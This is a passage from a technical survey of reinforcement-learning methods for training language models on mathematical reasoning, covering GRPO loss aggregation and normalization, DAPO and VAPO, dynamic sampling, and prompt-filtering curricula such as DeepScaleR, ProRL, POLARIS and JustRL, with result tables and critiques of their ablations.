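$$\frac{1}{BGL} \sum_{\text{prompts}} \sum_{\text{rollouts}} \sum_{\text{tokens}} \ell$$

Suppose a batch contains an easy prompt with rollouts of 500 and 1,500 tokens and a hard prompt with rollouts of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens. The table shows each rollout's share of the total weight, before multiplying by its advantage.

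| Rule | Easy, 500 | Easy, 1,500 | Hard, 2,000 | Hard, 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Prompt average | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Token average | 5% | 15% | 20% | 60% |
| Constant divisor | 5% | 15% | 20% | 60% |

Within a batch, the token average and the constant divisor differ only in scale. The constant divisor gives larger gradients in batches with longer rollouts, but the Adam optimizer cancels much of this difference because it divides its steps by a running measure of gradient size.

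Papers name these rules inconsistently. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses "token-mean" for an average over the whole batch. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines "token aggregation" with the formula for the prompt average, but also applies the term to Dr. GRPO, which uses a constant. It also attributes token aggregation to DAPO, a bundle of fixes that appeared in the same month as Dr. GRPO. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) calls the prompt average "length-rectified" GRPO. Readers comparing results need to check the formula, and preferably the code.

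### When long rollouts should count for more

Every rule except the rollout average gives long rollouts more weight than short ones. An unbiased gradient does the same, but the estimate becomes noisier when a few very long rollouts dominate it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore describes Dr. GRPO as accepting more variance to reduce bias.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues pointed out that the prompt average can also give wrong rollouts more total weight than right ones. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so right and wrong rollouts have equal total weight under the rollout average. Under the prompt average, if wrong rollouts are twice as long on average, they have twice the total weight. The paper calls this a bias, but the unbiased policy gradient has the same imbalance, so the objection is better understood as one about stability.

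Their own rule, *balanced aggregation*, averages separately over the tokens of correct rollouts and the tokens of incorrect rollouts, then weights each average by the number of rollouts in its set. They compared it with the rollout and prompt averages on two backbones and two sets of mathematics problems, training each run for 500 steps. The table gives mean@8 in percent, averaged over six tests, at its peak and at the end of training.

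| Training set and backbone | Rollout average | Prompt average | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8, then 34.5 | 36.0, then 33.6 | 36.3, then 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5, then 44.8 | 48.8, then 43.6 | 49.3, then 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1, then 31.7 | 35.4, then 32.9 | 34.2, then 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1, then 46.1 | 48.4, then 43.5 | 48.8, then 46.4 |

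Huang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the prompt average works better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the rollout average for Qwen3-1.7B, which holds in six of the eight comparisons. Their explanation is that the rollout average does the most harm when lengths vary widely, as they do for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the prompt average does the most harm when wrong answers are much longer than right ones, as they are for Qwen3-1.7B. This is plausible but not established, because the comparisons cover only two models, which also differ in size and pretraining.

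In all four settings, the prompt average lost the most accuracy between its peak and the end of training. Balanced aggregation had the best final score in three of them, leading the next-best rule by at most 2.1 points. The paper gives no error bars for these average scores.

The effect of dividing by length also depends on the task. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to find many objects in crowded images, where a good answer has to be long. Early in training, short rollouts were more likely to have positive advantages, and dividing by length gave each of their tokens extra weight. This pushed the policy toward listing fewer objects, so the team switched to Dr. GRPO's constant divisor.

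*EviRover* (2026) argues the opposite for agents that search and inspect images over many steps, favoring the rollout average. Redundant searches and failed attempts can make these agents' rollouts long, and a token average lets a few long rollouts dominate an update. This agrees with the explanation of Huang, Zeng and colleagues, since long failures create the gap in length that makes token weighting unstable.

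### Whether to keep the standard deviation

Removing the standard deviation changes what training maximizes. With large groups, Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of the average success rate $p$, which mean@k measures. GRPO follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ averaged over prompts. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Davis and Recht (2025). The derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.05$ or $0.95$. GRPO therefore gives almost twice as much weight to raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% as to raising it from 50% to 55%.

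Liu and colleagues are right that the division distorts the objective if the goal is the highest average accuracy and training has to give up accuracy on some prompts to gain it on others. But with or without the division, the objective reaches its maximum when the policy solves every prompt. If the policy can get close to that point, how quickly each method gets there matters more.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation speeds up training. Gradient methods can safely take larger steps where the objective curves less. For a toy policy with one logistic parameter, the slope of the success rate is $p(1-p)$ and its curvature is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, so both are small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Ge and colleagues prove that the reward variance bounds the curvature for a broader class of simple policies, so dividing by the standard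 deviation enlarges the steps on prompts where large steps are safe.

They also prove an upper bound on how slowly training converges. GRPO has a better bound than the unnormalized method when the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4 (the maximum is 0.5), as it was in their runs. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question and no interference between prompts. In practice the gradients of different prompts became less independent as training went on, and the methods performed alike for the first 100 steps even though the condition already held.

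Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on easy and hard parts of GSM8K with three scaling rules, using three runs for each. All three rules subtract the group's mean reward.

| Scaling | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

Normalizing each group scored two to four points higher than no normalization. Changing the scaling also changes the step size, which can distort such a comparison. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division by the standard deviation can shrink advantages by nearly a factor of 3 in a group of eight and by up to a factor of 10 in groups of 64 to 128. Ge and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose the one that worked best without normalization. They used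 it for all three rules, so their choice should not have favored GRPO.

The advantage disappeared in a test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 256 MATH problems, 68% of which the model could already solve. Over the last evaluations of three runs, accuracy on the training problems averaged 85.9% with GRPO's scaling and 86.1% without scaling. On a harder training set, GRPO's scaling finished about six points ahead on the AMC, a mathematics contest, but each method was run only once. The evidence favors per-group normalization when many prompts are unsolved and their success rates differ widely, but it makes little difference when only a few similar prompts are left to learn from.

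Group size also limits the effect. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong rollout, $\sigma$ lies between 0.331 and 0.5, so dividing by $\sigma$ changes the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most about 1.5. In a group of 64, the limit is about 4. Results from small groups may therefore understate both the benefit and the distortion.

Ge and colleagues also found a way to keep the normalized steps without changing the objective. Their variant, IS-GRPO, selects prompts in proportion to their estimated reward standard deviation, then divides by the standard deviation as usual. The two weightings cancel on average, so the average update follows the gradient of the plain success rate. IS-GRPO reached 87.1% in the 7B test, one point more than training without normalization, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs. Some of this lead probably came from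 the choice of prompts, since IS-GRPO seldom uses rollouts on problems that the model always or never solves.

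## DAPO and VAPO, two bundles of fixes from spring 2025

In March 2025, the same month as Dr. GRPO, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a bundle of changes to GRPO. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO, it scored 30% on AIME 2024, well below the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same algorithm and base model. The full bundle raised the score to 50% (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DAPO*). In April, a ByteDance team with many of the same members combined some of these changes with a better-trained critic in VAPO, a version of PPO that reached 60%.

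### Entropy collapse and the higher clipping bound

Yu and colleagues attributed part of their low first score to *entropy collapse*. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a choice between tokens at 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. In the team's first PPO and GRPO runs, entropy fell quickly and the rollouts in some groups became almost identical. A policy with such low entropy rarely finds new solutions. It also learns less from each batch, because identical rollouts all have an advantage of zero.

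PPO's clipping contributes to the collapse because it limits the ratio between new and old probabilities, not the difference. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002 before clipping removes its gradient. A token at 0.9 never reaches its bound, so it can gain up to 0.1, fifty times as much. Training can therefore quickly reinforce tokens the policy already favors, while a rare token that leads to a right answer gains little from each batch. In the team's runs, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2.

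DAPO's fix, *Clip-Higher*, raises the upper $\epsilon$ to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, so the band runs from 0.8 to 1.28. The token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. If every batch raised it to its limit, it would climb from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. The bound matters because DAPO makes 16 updates with each batch instead of one.

The team kept the lower bound because loosening it would let updates push the probabilities of rare tokens with negative advantages further toward zero. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) supports both choices with experiments in which a larger upper $\epsilon$ slowed or even reversed the collapse and a larger lower $\epsilon$ made it worse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also tries a lower $\epsilon$ of 0.12, which removes the gradient sooner from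 tokens that training is making less likely.

Other teams found that Clip-Higher did not always prevent entropy collapse. In the training runs that *What Broke & Why* describes, it only delayed the collapse. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) used fixed bounds to raise and lower entropy on a schedule, but entropy did not follow the schedule and still collapsed. The paper's explanation is that a fixed bound treats all tokens alike.

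Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, either. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) compared clipping rules over three matched runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing the upper bound raised the average pass@32 but left mean@32 about the same, so the policy kept more variety without becoming more accurate. Lian (2025) added an entropy bonus to PPO in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, and accuracy fell. Yu and colleagues saw better results when entropy rose slowly, but they associated very high entropy with gibberish and repetition. VAPO later outscored DAPO even though VAPO's entropy fell lower late in training.

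### Dynamic sampling

A policy that solves a prompt with probability $p$ gets all $G$ rollouts right or all of them wrong with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes. For DAPO's groups of 16, this probability is 19% at $p = 0.9$, 44% at $p = 0.95$ and 85% at $p = 0.99$. These zero-variance groups add nothing to the policy gradient. As the policy improves, more prompts produce them, so fewer prompts contribute to each update and the gradient becomes noisier.

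Zero-variance groups can also do harm if the loss includes a KL penalty or an entropy term, since they still contribute to that term. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists this among the reasons that the developers of DAPO and the Skywork-OR1 model gave for removing these groups.

*Dynamic sampling* discards zero-variance groups and generates rollouts for other prompts until the batch contains 512 prompts with mixed results. The filter depends only on correctness, so it discards an all-correct group even if a length penalty has given the rollouts different rewards.

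Moving on to other prompts saves compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of rollouts needed if the same prompt is sampled until at least one rollout is right and one is wrong. If each rollout is right with probability $p$, the number is $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which is 3 at $p = 0.5$ but 100 at $p = 0.99$. The paper attributes this procedure to DAPO, but DAPO's published algorithm drops the prompt instead.

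### Overlong rollouts and the KL penalty

DAPO limits rollouts to 20,480 tokens. A rollout that reaches the limit stops before it gives an answer, and the default rule treats it as wrong even if its reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues found that this made the reward noisy and disrupted training.

DAPO tests two ways of handling overlong rollouts. *Overlong filtering* leaves truncated rollouts out of the loss. The *soft length penalty* gradually lowers the reward as a rollout nears the length limit. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to 1 at 20,480. DAPO gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty range, receives 0.5.

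According to Zhang and colleagues, the Skywork-OR1 team tested filtering out truncated rollouts but saw no improvement in later training, when the length limit was typically 32,000 tokens, so the team kept those rollouts.

DAPO also drops the KL penalty. Yu and colleagues reason that a policy learning to write long solutions moves far from its starting model anyway, so there is no need to hold it close. They did not report testing this change separately, but the Skywork-OR1 team did, on a 7-billion-parameter model. They found that the penalty kept the policy so close to the reference model that its AIME 2024 score leveled off. Two other projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and still reported substantial gains.

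A weak KL penalty may be useful when the gradient is noisy. In Lian's GRPO runs, coefficients of 0.0075 and 0.01 gave the best accuracy. Smaller values did not help, and 0.04 was clearly worse. With only two rollouts per group, DAPO without a KL penalty performed poorly and its gradients became much larger.

### DAPO's gains step by step

DAPO's remaining change is to average the loss over tokens, where GRPO averages it over rollouts. The paper's formula averages over one group, while the code averages over a mini-batch. The table below shows how the AIME 2024 score (mean@32) rose as the team added each change.

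The last column comes from verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the open-source library the team used. Two contributors to the DAPO paper reran the full recipe and two reduced versions. None of the reruns used overlong filtering.

| Recipe | Score in the paper | Step | Score in the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 | |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | +2 | |
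| + soft length penalty | 41 | +3 | 44 |
| + token average | 42 | +1 | 50 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 | 52 |

The gain from each change depends on which changes came before it. The five changes could be added in 120 different orders, and the paper reports one. The token average, for example, makes long, rambling wrong answers count for more in the loss. The team added it after two other changes that already dealt with overlong rollouts, so it may have had less left to fix. Yu and colleagues kept it mainly because it made training more stable.

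The table is not a strict sequence, either. Overlong filtering accounts for the first 6 points, but according to verl, most of the paper's runs, including the best one, which scored 50%, left it out because it overlaps with the soft length penalty.

Even with the order unchanged, the gain is split very differently in the reruns. The token average added 1 point in the paper and 6 in the reruns, while dynamic sampling added 8 in the paper and 2 in the reruns. The 44% run used a different type of GPU and older software, which may explain part of the difference. Chance may also explain some of it, since a score based on 32 samples for each of 30 problems has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, not counting the variation between training runs.

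The starting score of 30% is as uncertain as the steps. DeepSeek's GRPO run on the same backbone scored 17 points higher, a gap nearly as large as DAPO's entire gain. Yu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek left important details out of its paper. One possible factor is the clipping bound, which DeepSeek had set far higher than 0.2 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. The teams also used different training data. DAPO trained on 17,000 contest problems, rewritten so that every answer was a whole number, which reduces checking errors. The full bundle beat DeepSeek's run by only 3 points, and that difference may not come from the algorithm.

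### VAPO's critic

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *VAPO* that training with a good critic should be able to reach higher performance than training with a group average, because a critic can score individual tokens. Their plain PPO run on Qwen2.5-32B, which had a bad critic, reached only 5% on AIME 2024, and its rollouts shrank until the model answered without reasoning.

VAPO changes how the critic learns and how PPO uses it. The first two changes come from VC-PPO, an earlier method by several of the same researchers.

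*Critic pretraining* gives the critic a better starting point. The plain PPO run, like many others, started its critic from a reward model, which is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The critic therefore predicts higher values as a rollout progresses, which gives early tokens positive advantages whether or not they help. Yue and colleagues first keep the policy fixed and train the critic for 50 steps on the rewards that the policy's rollouts receive.

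*Decoupled advantage estimation* uses different values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. At the usual 0.95, the final reward has almost no weight in the training targets for early tokens, so the critic learns mostly from its own predictions. VAPO sets $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic so that it learns from the actual outcome. It uses a smaller $\lambda$ to compute the policy's advantages, which reduces noise.

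*Length-adaptive advantage estimation* chooses the policy's $\lambda$ according to the rollout's length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\, l}$$

This gives a $\lambda$ of 0.95 for a rollout of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The weight on later changes in the critic's prediction halves about every 14 tokens in the shorter rollout and every 350 in the longer one, which is roughly 3.5% of the length in both. The final reward still has practically no direct weight in the first token's advantage, so VAPO relies heavily on its critic. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the earlier PPO run on the same backbone, set $\lambda$ to 1 and used its critic only as a baseline.

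VAPO also takes Clip-Higher and the token average from DAPO. It adds an imitation loss, with a weight of 0.1, that raises the probability of correct rollouts. It samples 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts, whereas the plain PPO run sampled one for each of 8,192 prompts.

### Why VAPO's losses add up to more than its gain

Yue and colleagues removed each of the seven changes in turn and trained again.

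| Change removed | AIME 2024 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Critic pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| Decoupled advantage estimation | 33 | 27 |
| Length-adaptive advantage estimation | 45 | 15 |
| Clip-Higher | 46 | 14 |
| Token average | 53 | 7 |
| Imitation loss | 54 | 6 |
| 16 rollouts per prompt | 55 | 5 |

The losses add up to 123 points, but VAPO's total gain over plain PPO is 55, from 5 to 60. If the changes worked independently, the two figures would be equal.

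The sum is larger because some changes work only when others are present. Suppose two changes add nothing separately but 50 points together. Removing either one lowers the score by 50 points, so the losses sum to 100, twice the actual gain. In VAPO, the other six changes depend largely on critic pretraining. Without it, training collapses much as plain PPO does, and the six together raise the score by only 6 points. The 49 points lost by removing critic pretraining therefore include most of what the six contribute, and the losses from removing each of the six count those contributions again.

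Yue and colleagues describe the combination as better than the sum of its parts. That is plausible, but to show it they would also need to test each change alone on plain PPO.

The two changes that DAPO and VAPO share appear to help much more in VAPO's table than in DAPO's. Clip-Higher accounts for 14 points in VAPO's table and 2 in DAPO's, and the token average accounts for 7 and 1. The papers use different algorithms and also measure the changes differently, since DAPO adds them to a weak recipe and VAPO removes them from a strong one. Neither table shows how much either change helps in general.

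VAPO's gain also depends on its very weak baseline. Open-Reasoner-Zero had already reached 48.1% with PPO on this backbone, using different data, so VAPO's lead over a working version of PPO is closer to 12 points than 55. Open-Reasoner-Zero set the policy's $\lambda$ to 1. The leave-one-out table has no run with that setting, so it doesn't show whether the length-adaptive rule is better than this simpler choice.

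VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO is unlikely to be luck, because three VAPO runs all peaked at 60% or 61%. It is less clear how much of the lead comes from the critic. The imitation loss, which DAPO lacks, accounts for 6 points in the leave-one-out test, and a critic-free method could use it too. VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% as many updates, but each update also trained a critic. On the other hand, VAPO does not use dynamic sampling, so it does not generate rollouts only to discard them.

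### Whether dynamic sampling pays for its extra rollouts

Yu and colleagues report that training with dynamic sampling reached the same score in less time, despite the extra rollouts, because it needed fewer steps. In their system, generation time depended mostly on the longest rollouts in a batch, so extra shorter ones added little time.

Progress charts can leave out the extra rollouts that dynamic sampling generates. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that results with dynamic sampling usually count only the steps that update the policy, while the number of sampling steps can be, for example, five times higher. An example configuration in verl generates rollouts for 1,536 prompts at a time and trains on 512, so it produces at least three times as many rollouts as it uses. DAPO's claim to have beaten DeepSeek's run with half the training steps also counts updates. Both teams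 used 512 rollouts per update, so the comparison is fair for rollouts used in training but not for the total generated.

If generation normally takes two-thirds of each step, tripling the rollouts makes a step 2.3 times as long, unless the extra rollouts run on GPUs that would otherwise be idle. Dynamic sampling then saves time only if it cuts the number of steps by more than half.

Two later studies measured the overhead of dynamic sampling on other tasks. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Dynamic sampling added more than 25% to the time per step. Accuracy with it peaked around step 75, and training without it later reached higher accuracy. Lian suggests that the method discards correct answers and then reinforces inferior ones. But DAPO's rule discards whole groups, never just the correct answers within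 a group, so the reason for the result is unclear.

Lian then compared DAPO without dynamic sampling to GRPO and PPO on four general benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
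| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

DAPO's other changes improved on GRPO by 2.5 points on GSM8K, 1.8 on MMLU-Pro and less than a point on the other two benchmarks. These results come from a small model and one narrow training task, so they are weak evidence of how the changes would affect long solutions to contest problems.

*MR-IQA-2* (2026) trains a model to rate the quality of images. Under GRPO, about 16% of its groups had zero variance. Dynamic sampling removed them and slightly raised two measures of correlation between the model's ratings and the reference scores, by 0.006 and 0.008. But it needed 1.87 times as many rollouts and 39.5% more time per pass through the data, and the team went back to GRPO. Replacing 16% of the groups should take only about 1.2 times as many rollouts, so the program may have generated replacements in large batches and thrown the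 surplus away.

A fair comparison also has to account for batch size and learning rate, because dynamic sampling changes how many useful prompts each update contains. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* found that changing either the number of prompts per step or the learning rate can change which prompt-selection method looks better. Earlier comparisons apparently kept both fixed.

Dropping zero-variance groups without replacing them takes less compute. *Selective Rollout* (2026) measured a 32.2% reduction in the time spent on training updates but none in generation time, because the rewards used for filtering are available only after the rollouts have been generated. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to reduce generation time as well by first estimating each prompt's difficulty, then generating rollouts only for prompts that the policy is likely to solve some of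 the time.

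## Prompt filtering, curricula and staged training, 2025 to 2026

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards uninformative prompts only after the policy has answered them. From February 2025, other teams tried to use rollouts more efficiently by choosing training problems more carefully, or by changing the length limit and other settings during training. Many started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's solutions, so their results are easier to compare than most. In November 2025, a recipe with almost none of these refinements scored slightly higher than a leading recipe on that model.

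### Why middling prompts carry the most signal

GRPO's update for a prompt is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate, but the resulting gain in success rate depends even more on $p$. In the toy policy with one logistic parameter, where the slope of the success rate is $p(1-p)$, one update raises the success rate in proportion to

$$\left[p(1-p)\right]^{3/2}.$$

This is 0.125 at $p = 0.5$, 0.027 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.0027 at $p = 0.02$. An update on a prompt that the policy solves half the time therefore yields about 5 times the gain of an update on a prompt it solves 10% of the time, and about 46 times the gain on one it solves 2% of the time.

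The formula is symmetric, so it gives a prompt the model solves 98% of the time the same low value as one it solves 2% of the time. But training on other problems may raise the hard prompt's solve rate into the middle range, while the model has almost nothing left to learn from the easy one. This is a reason to filter out easy prompts more strictly than hard ones.

### Raising the length limit in stages

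Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepScaleR in February 2025. They trained the 1.5B backbone on about 40,000 contest problems, starting with a limit of 8K tokens and raising it to 16K at step 1,040 and 24K at step 1,520. A short limit saves generation time and encourages brevity.

The AIME 2024 score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. The scores for the three stages were 33%, 38% and 43%, according to the model page for *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, from the same team. About 70% of the gain therefore came after the first increase in the limit, in the last 40% of the steps.

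DeepScaleR's run took 3,800 GPU-hours. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating DeepSeek's procedure on this model, with about 8,000 steps and a length limit of at least 32K tokens, would take 70,000, or 18 times as many. DeepScaleR trained for about 1,750 steps, which accounts for a factor of 4.6. Shorter rollouts and other differences account for the remaining factor of about 4.

In *FastCuRL*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025) saw from DeepScaleR's logs that the 8K limit had cut off about 42% of rollouts at the start of training. They noticed that longer questions tended to get longer answers, so they sorted the same problems by question length. They trained on the shorter questions at 8K, all questions at 16K, the longer questions at 24K, and then all questions at 16K again. After about 860 steps on eight GPUs, their model averaged 57.5% on five tests, compared with 56.9% for DeepScaleR.

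The details of the schedule seem to have mattered less than whether training used a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. Changing the fourth stage's limit to 24K or 32K lowered the average by only about one point. In a fifth stage, runs with the penalty and bonus reached at most 56.7%, while a run without either reached 61.6%, although it may also have lasted longer. Song and colleagues chose among schedules by their averages on the same five tests they reported, so the scores are somewhat too favorable.

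### ProRL's eight runs and its resets

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trained the same backbone for thousands of steps. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, describe a version with eight consecutive runs on 136,000 prompts. Only 40,000 were mathematics problems, and the rest covered code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

The team kept a small KL penalty because it made training more stable. But as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, the penalty can dominate the loss and stop the policy from improving. The team therefore replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. When they extended the first run without this reset, its score on programming contests fell sharply.

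The team made most later changes in response to problems during training. In the third run the policy began repeating its answers without stopping, so in the next two runs the team penalized rollouts that did not end properly. When progress slowed, the team doubled the group size to 32, and in the last run it raised the length limit from 8K to 16K tokens.

The eight runs took about 16,000 GPU-hours and raised mathematics scores by an average of 14.7 points. Logic puzzle scores rose by 54.8 points, but part of that gain came from formatting, because the starting model had been putting its answers in the wrong kind of tag. The team used a validation set that included AIME 2024 to decide when to intervene, so the model's score on that test may be slightly inflated. ProRL-V2, released in August 2025, added about 1,000 training steps and a scheduled length penalty.

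### POLARIS and the filtering of easy problems

DeepScaleR's recipe worked less well on stronger models. In *POLARIS*, An, Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DeepScaleR's problems and saw only marginal gains, because the average reward soon passed 0.7. They then sampled eight solutions to each problem and found that the model solved most of them either every time or never.

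POLARIS compared three training sets: all 40,000 problems, the 26,000 that the model did not solve on all eight attempts, and the 19,000 that it solved on at most four. The 26,000-problem set gave the best results. This fits the argument for removing easy prompts while keeping hard ones, but the weaker result with 19,000 problems shows that a set can also become too hard. After each training stage, POLARIS also drops problems that the policy now solves more than 90% of the time.

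POLARIS also raises the *sampling temperature*, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 1.5 changes them to about 72% and 28%. Training makes rollouts more alike, so An and colleagues raised the temperature after each stage to restore variety. For the 7B model, they raised it from 0.7 to 1.0 and then to 1.1. A run at a constant temperature did worse.

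Two further changes can substitute for dynamic sampling and use less compute. One replaces zero-variance groups with copies of useful groups from the same batch. The other saves a correct rollout from an earlier pass through the data and swaps it into a group whose rollouts are all wrong, which makes the data slightly off-policy.

The 4-billion-parameter POLARIS model scored 79.4% on AIME 2025. Its successor in *Polaris V2*, trained with a new filtering rule, scored 89.5% on AIME 2026. It also started from a newer backbone, so comparing the two scores does not isolate the effect of the rule.

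### QuestA's partial solutions

Hard problems are useful for training only if the policy sometimes solves them. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) made hard problems easier by adding the first half of a written solution to the prompt. Once progress stopped, it reduced the hint to the first quarter of the solution. It tested the model without hints.

Li and colleagues prove that a suitable hint reduces the required number of samples to roughly its square root. For example, if a solution has two difficult steps and the policy finds each with a probability of 1%, it solves the problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If a hint supplies the first step, the policy succeeds about once in 100.

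They also tested the effect of difficulty alone, with about 4,000 problems in each set and 1,000 steps of GRPO. Training on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight lowered pass@k at large $k$, while training on problems it solved at most once raised pass@k, but slowly. With hints, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a stronger backbone of the same size, improved from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024 and from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025. The hints came from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the method needs a stronger model or another source of worked solutions.

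### BroRL's 512 rollouts per prompt

Sampling more rollouts per prompt is another way to get signal from a hard problem. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts and a 99% chance in 512. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training the ProRL-V2 model with 512 rollouts for each of 128 prompts, and compared this with 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts.

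| Continued training | Steps | Hours | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 |
| 16 rollouts | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 |
| 512 rollouts | 134 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 |
| 512 rollouts | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 |

Dynamic sampling kept 62% of the rollouts in the large groups and 41% in the small ones. The GPUs also generated text about twice as fast with the large groups, because many rollouts shared a prompt. Over the whole run, including training, this came to about 47% more rollouts per hour.

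The larger groups raised mean accuracy by only 0.0033 (a third of a percentage point) across more than 10,000 problem instances, for about the same training time. The $p$-value is below one in a million, but it accounts only for variation between test problems, not between training runs. The team also raised the learning rate for the larger batches, so group size was not the only difference.

### Selecting prompts by length

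Length-aware sampling, or *LSPO* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2025), adds a second filter after dynamic sampling. It ranks the remaining prompts by average rollout length, then keeps the 30% with the shortest rollouts and those between the 65th and 95th percentiles. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina reason that short answers indicate confident solutions, while long ones indicate problems the policy can still learn from.

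In six comparisons on two backbones, the filter raised the average over three tests by 0.7 to 2.4 points. Every run lasted 24 hours, so these gains already account for the time lost by discarding 40% of the prompts. But the result may be fragile. On one backbone, the score was 37.9% without the filter and 38.6% with it. When the filter kept the 60th to 90th percentiles instead of the 65th to 95th, the score fell to 37.8%. A real effect of length should not disappear after such a small shift, so the 0.7-point gain could be noise.

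### JustRL's single stage

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked whether any of these techniques were necessary. They trained the 1.5B backbone with ordinary GRPO in a single stage, with eight rollouts per prompt and a 16K limit. They used DAPO's 17,000 problems and its higher clipping bound, but no dynamic sampling or KL penalty, and kept the settings fixed during the run. The table gives mean@k in percent, with four samples per problem on three of the nine tests and 32 on the rest.

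| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of nine mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 29.90 | 22.40 | 37.65 |
| DeepScaleR | 40.21 | 28.65 | 44.88 |
| ProRL-V2 | 51.87 | 35.73 | 53.08 |
| JustRL | 52.60 | 38.75 | 54.87 |

JustRL leads ProRL-V2 by 1.8 points, and a third of that lead comes from one contest, BRUMO 2025. ProRL was also trained on code, science and puzzles, while JustRL was trained only on mathematics. JustRL is therefore not clearly the better algorithm, but its score shows that this backbone can reach good results without stages or resets.

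He and colleagues then tried two common additions. With DAPO's soft length penalty, the AIME 2024 score leveled off at about 50%, compared with 55% for the simple recipe. Adding a more lenient checker, which rejects fewer correct answers, lowered the plateau to 45%. Entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 in both runs, about half its usual level, which suggests that the policy had stopped exploring. The team suspects that a strict checker forces the policy to be more precise, but it did not test the lenient checker without the penalty.

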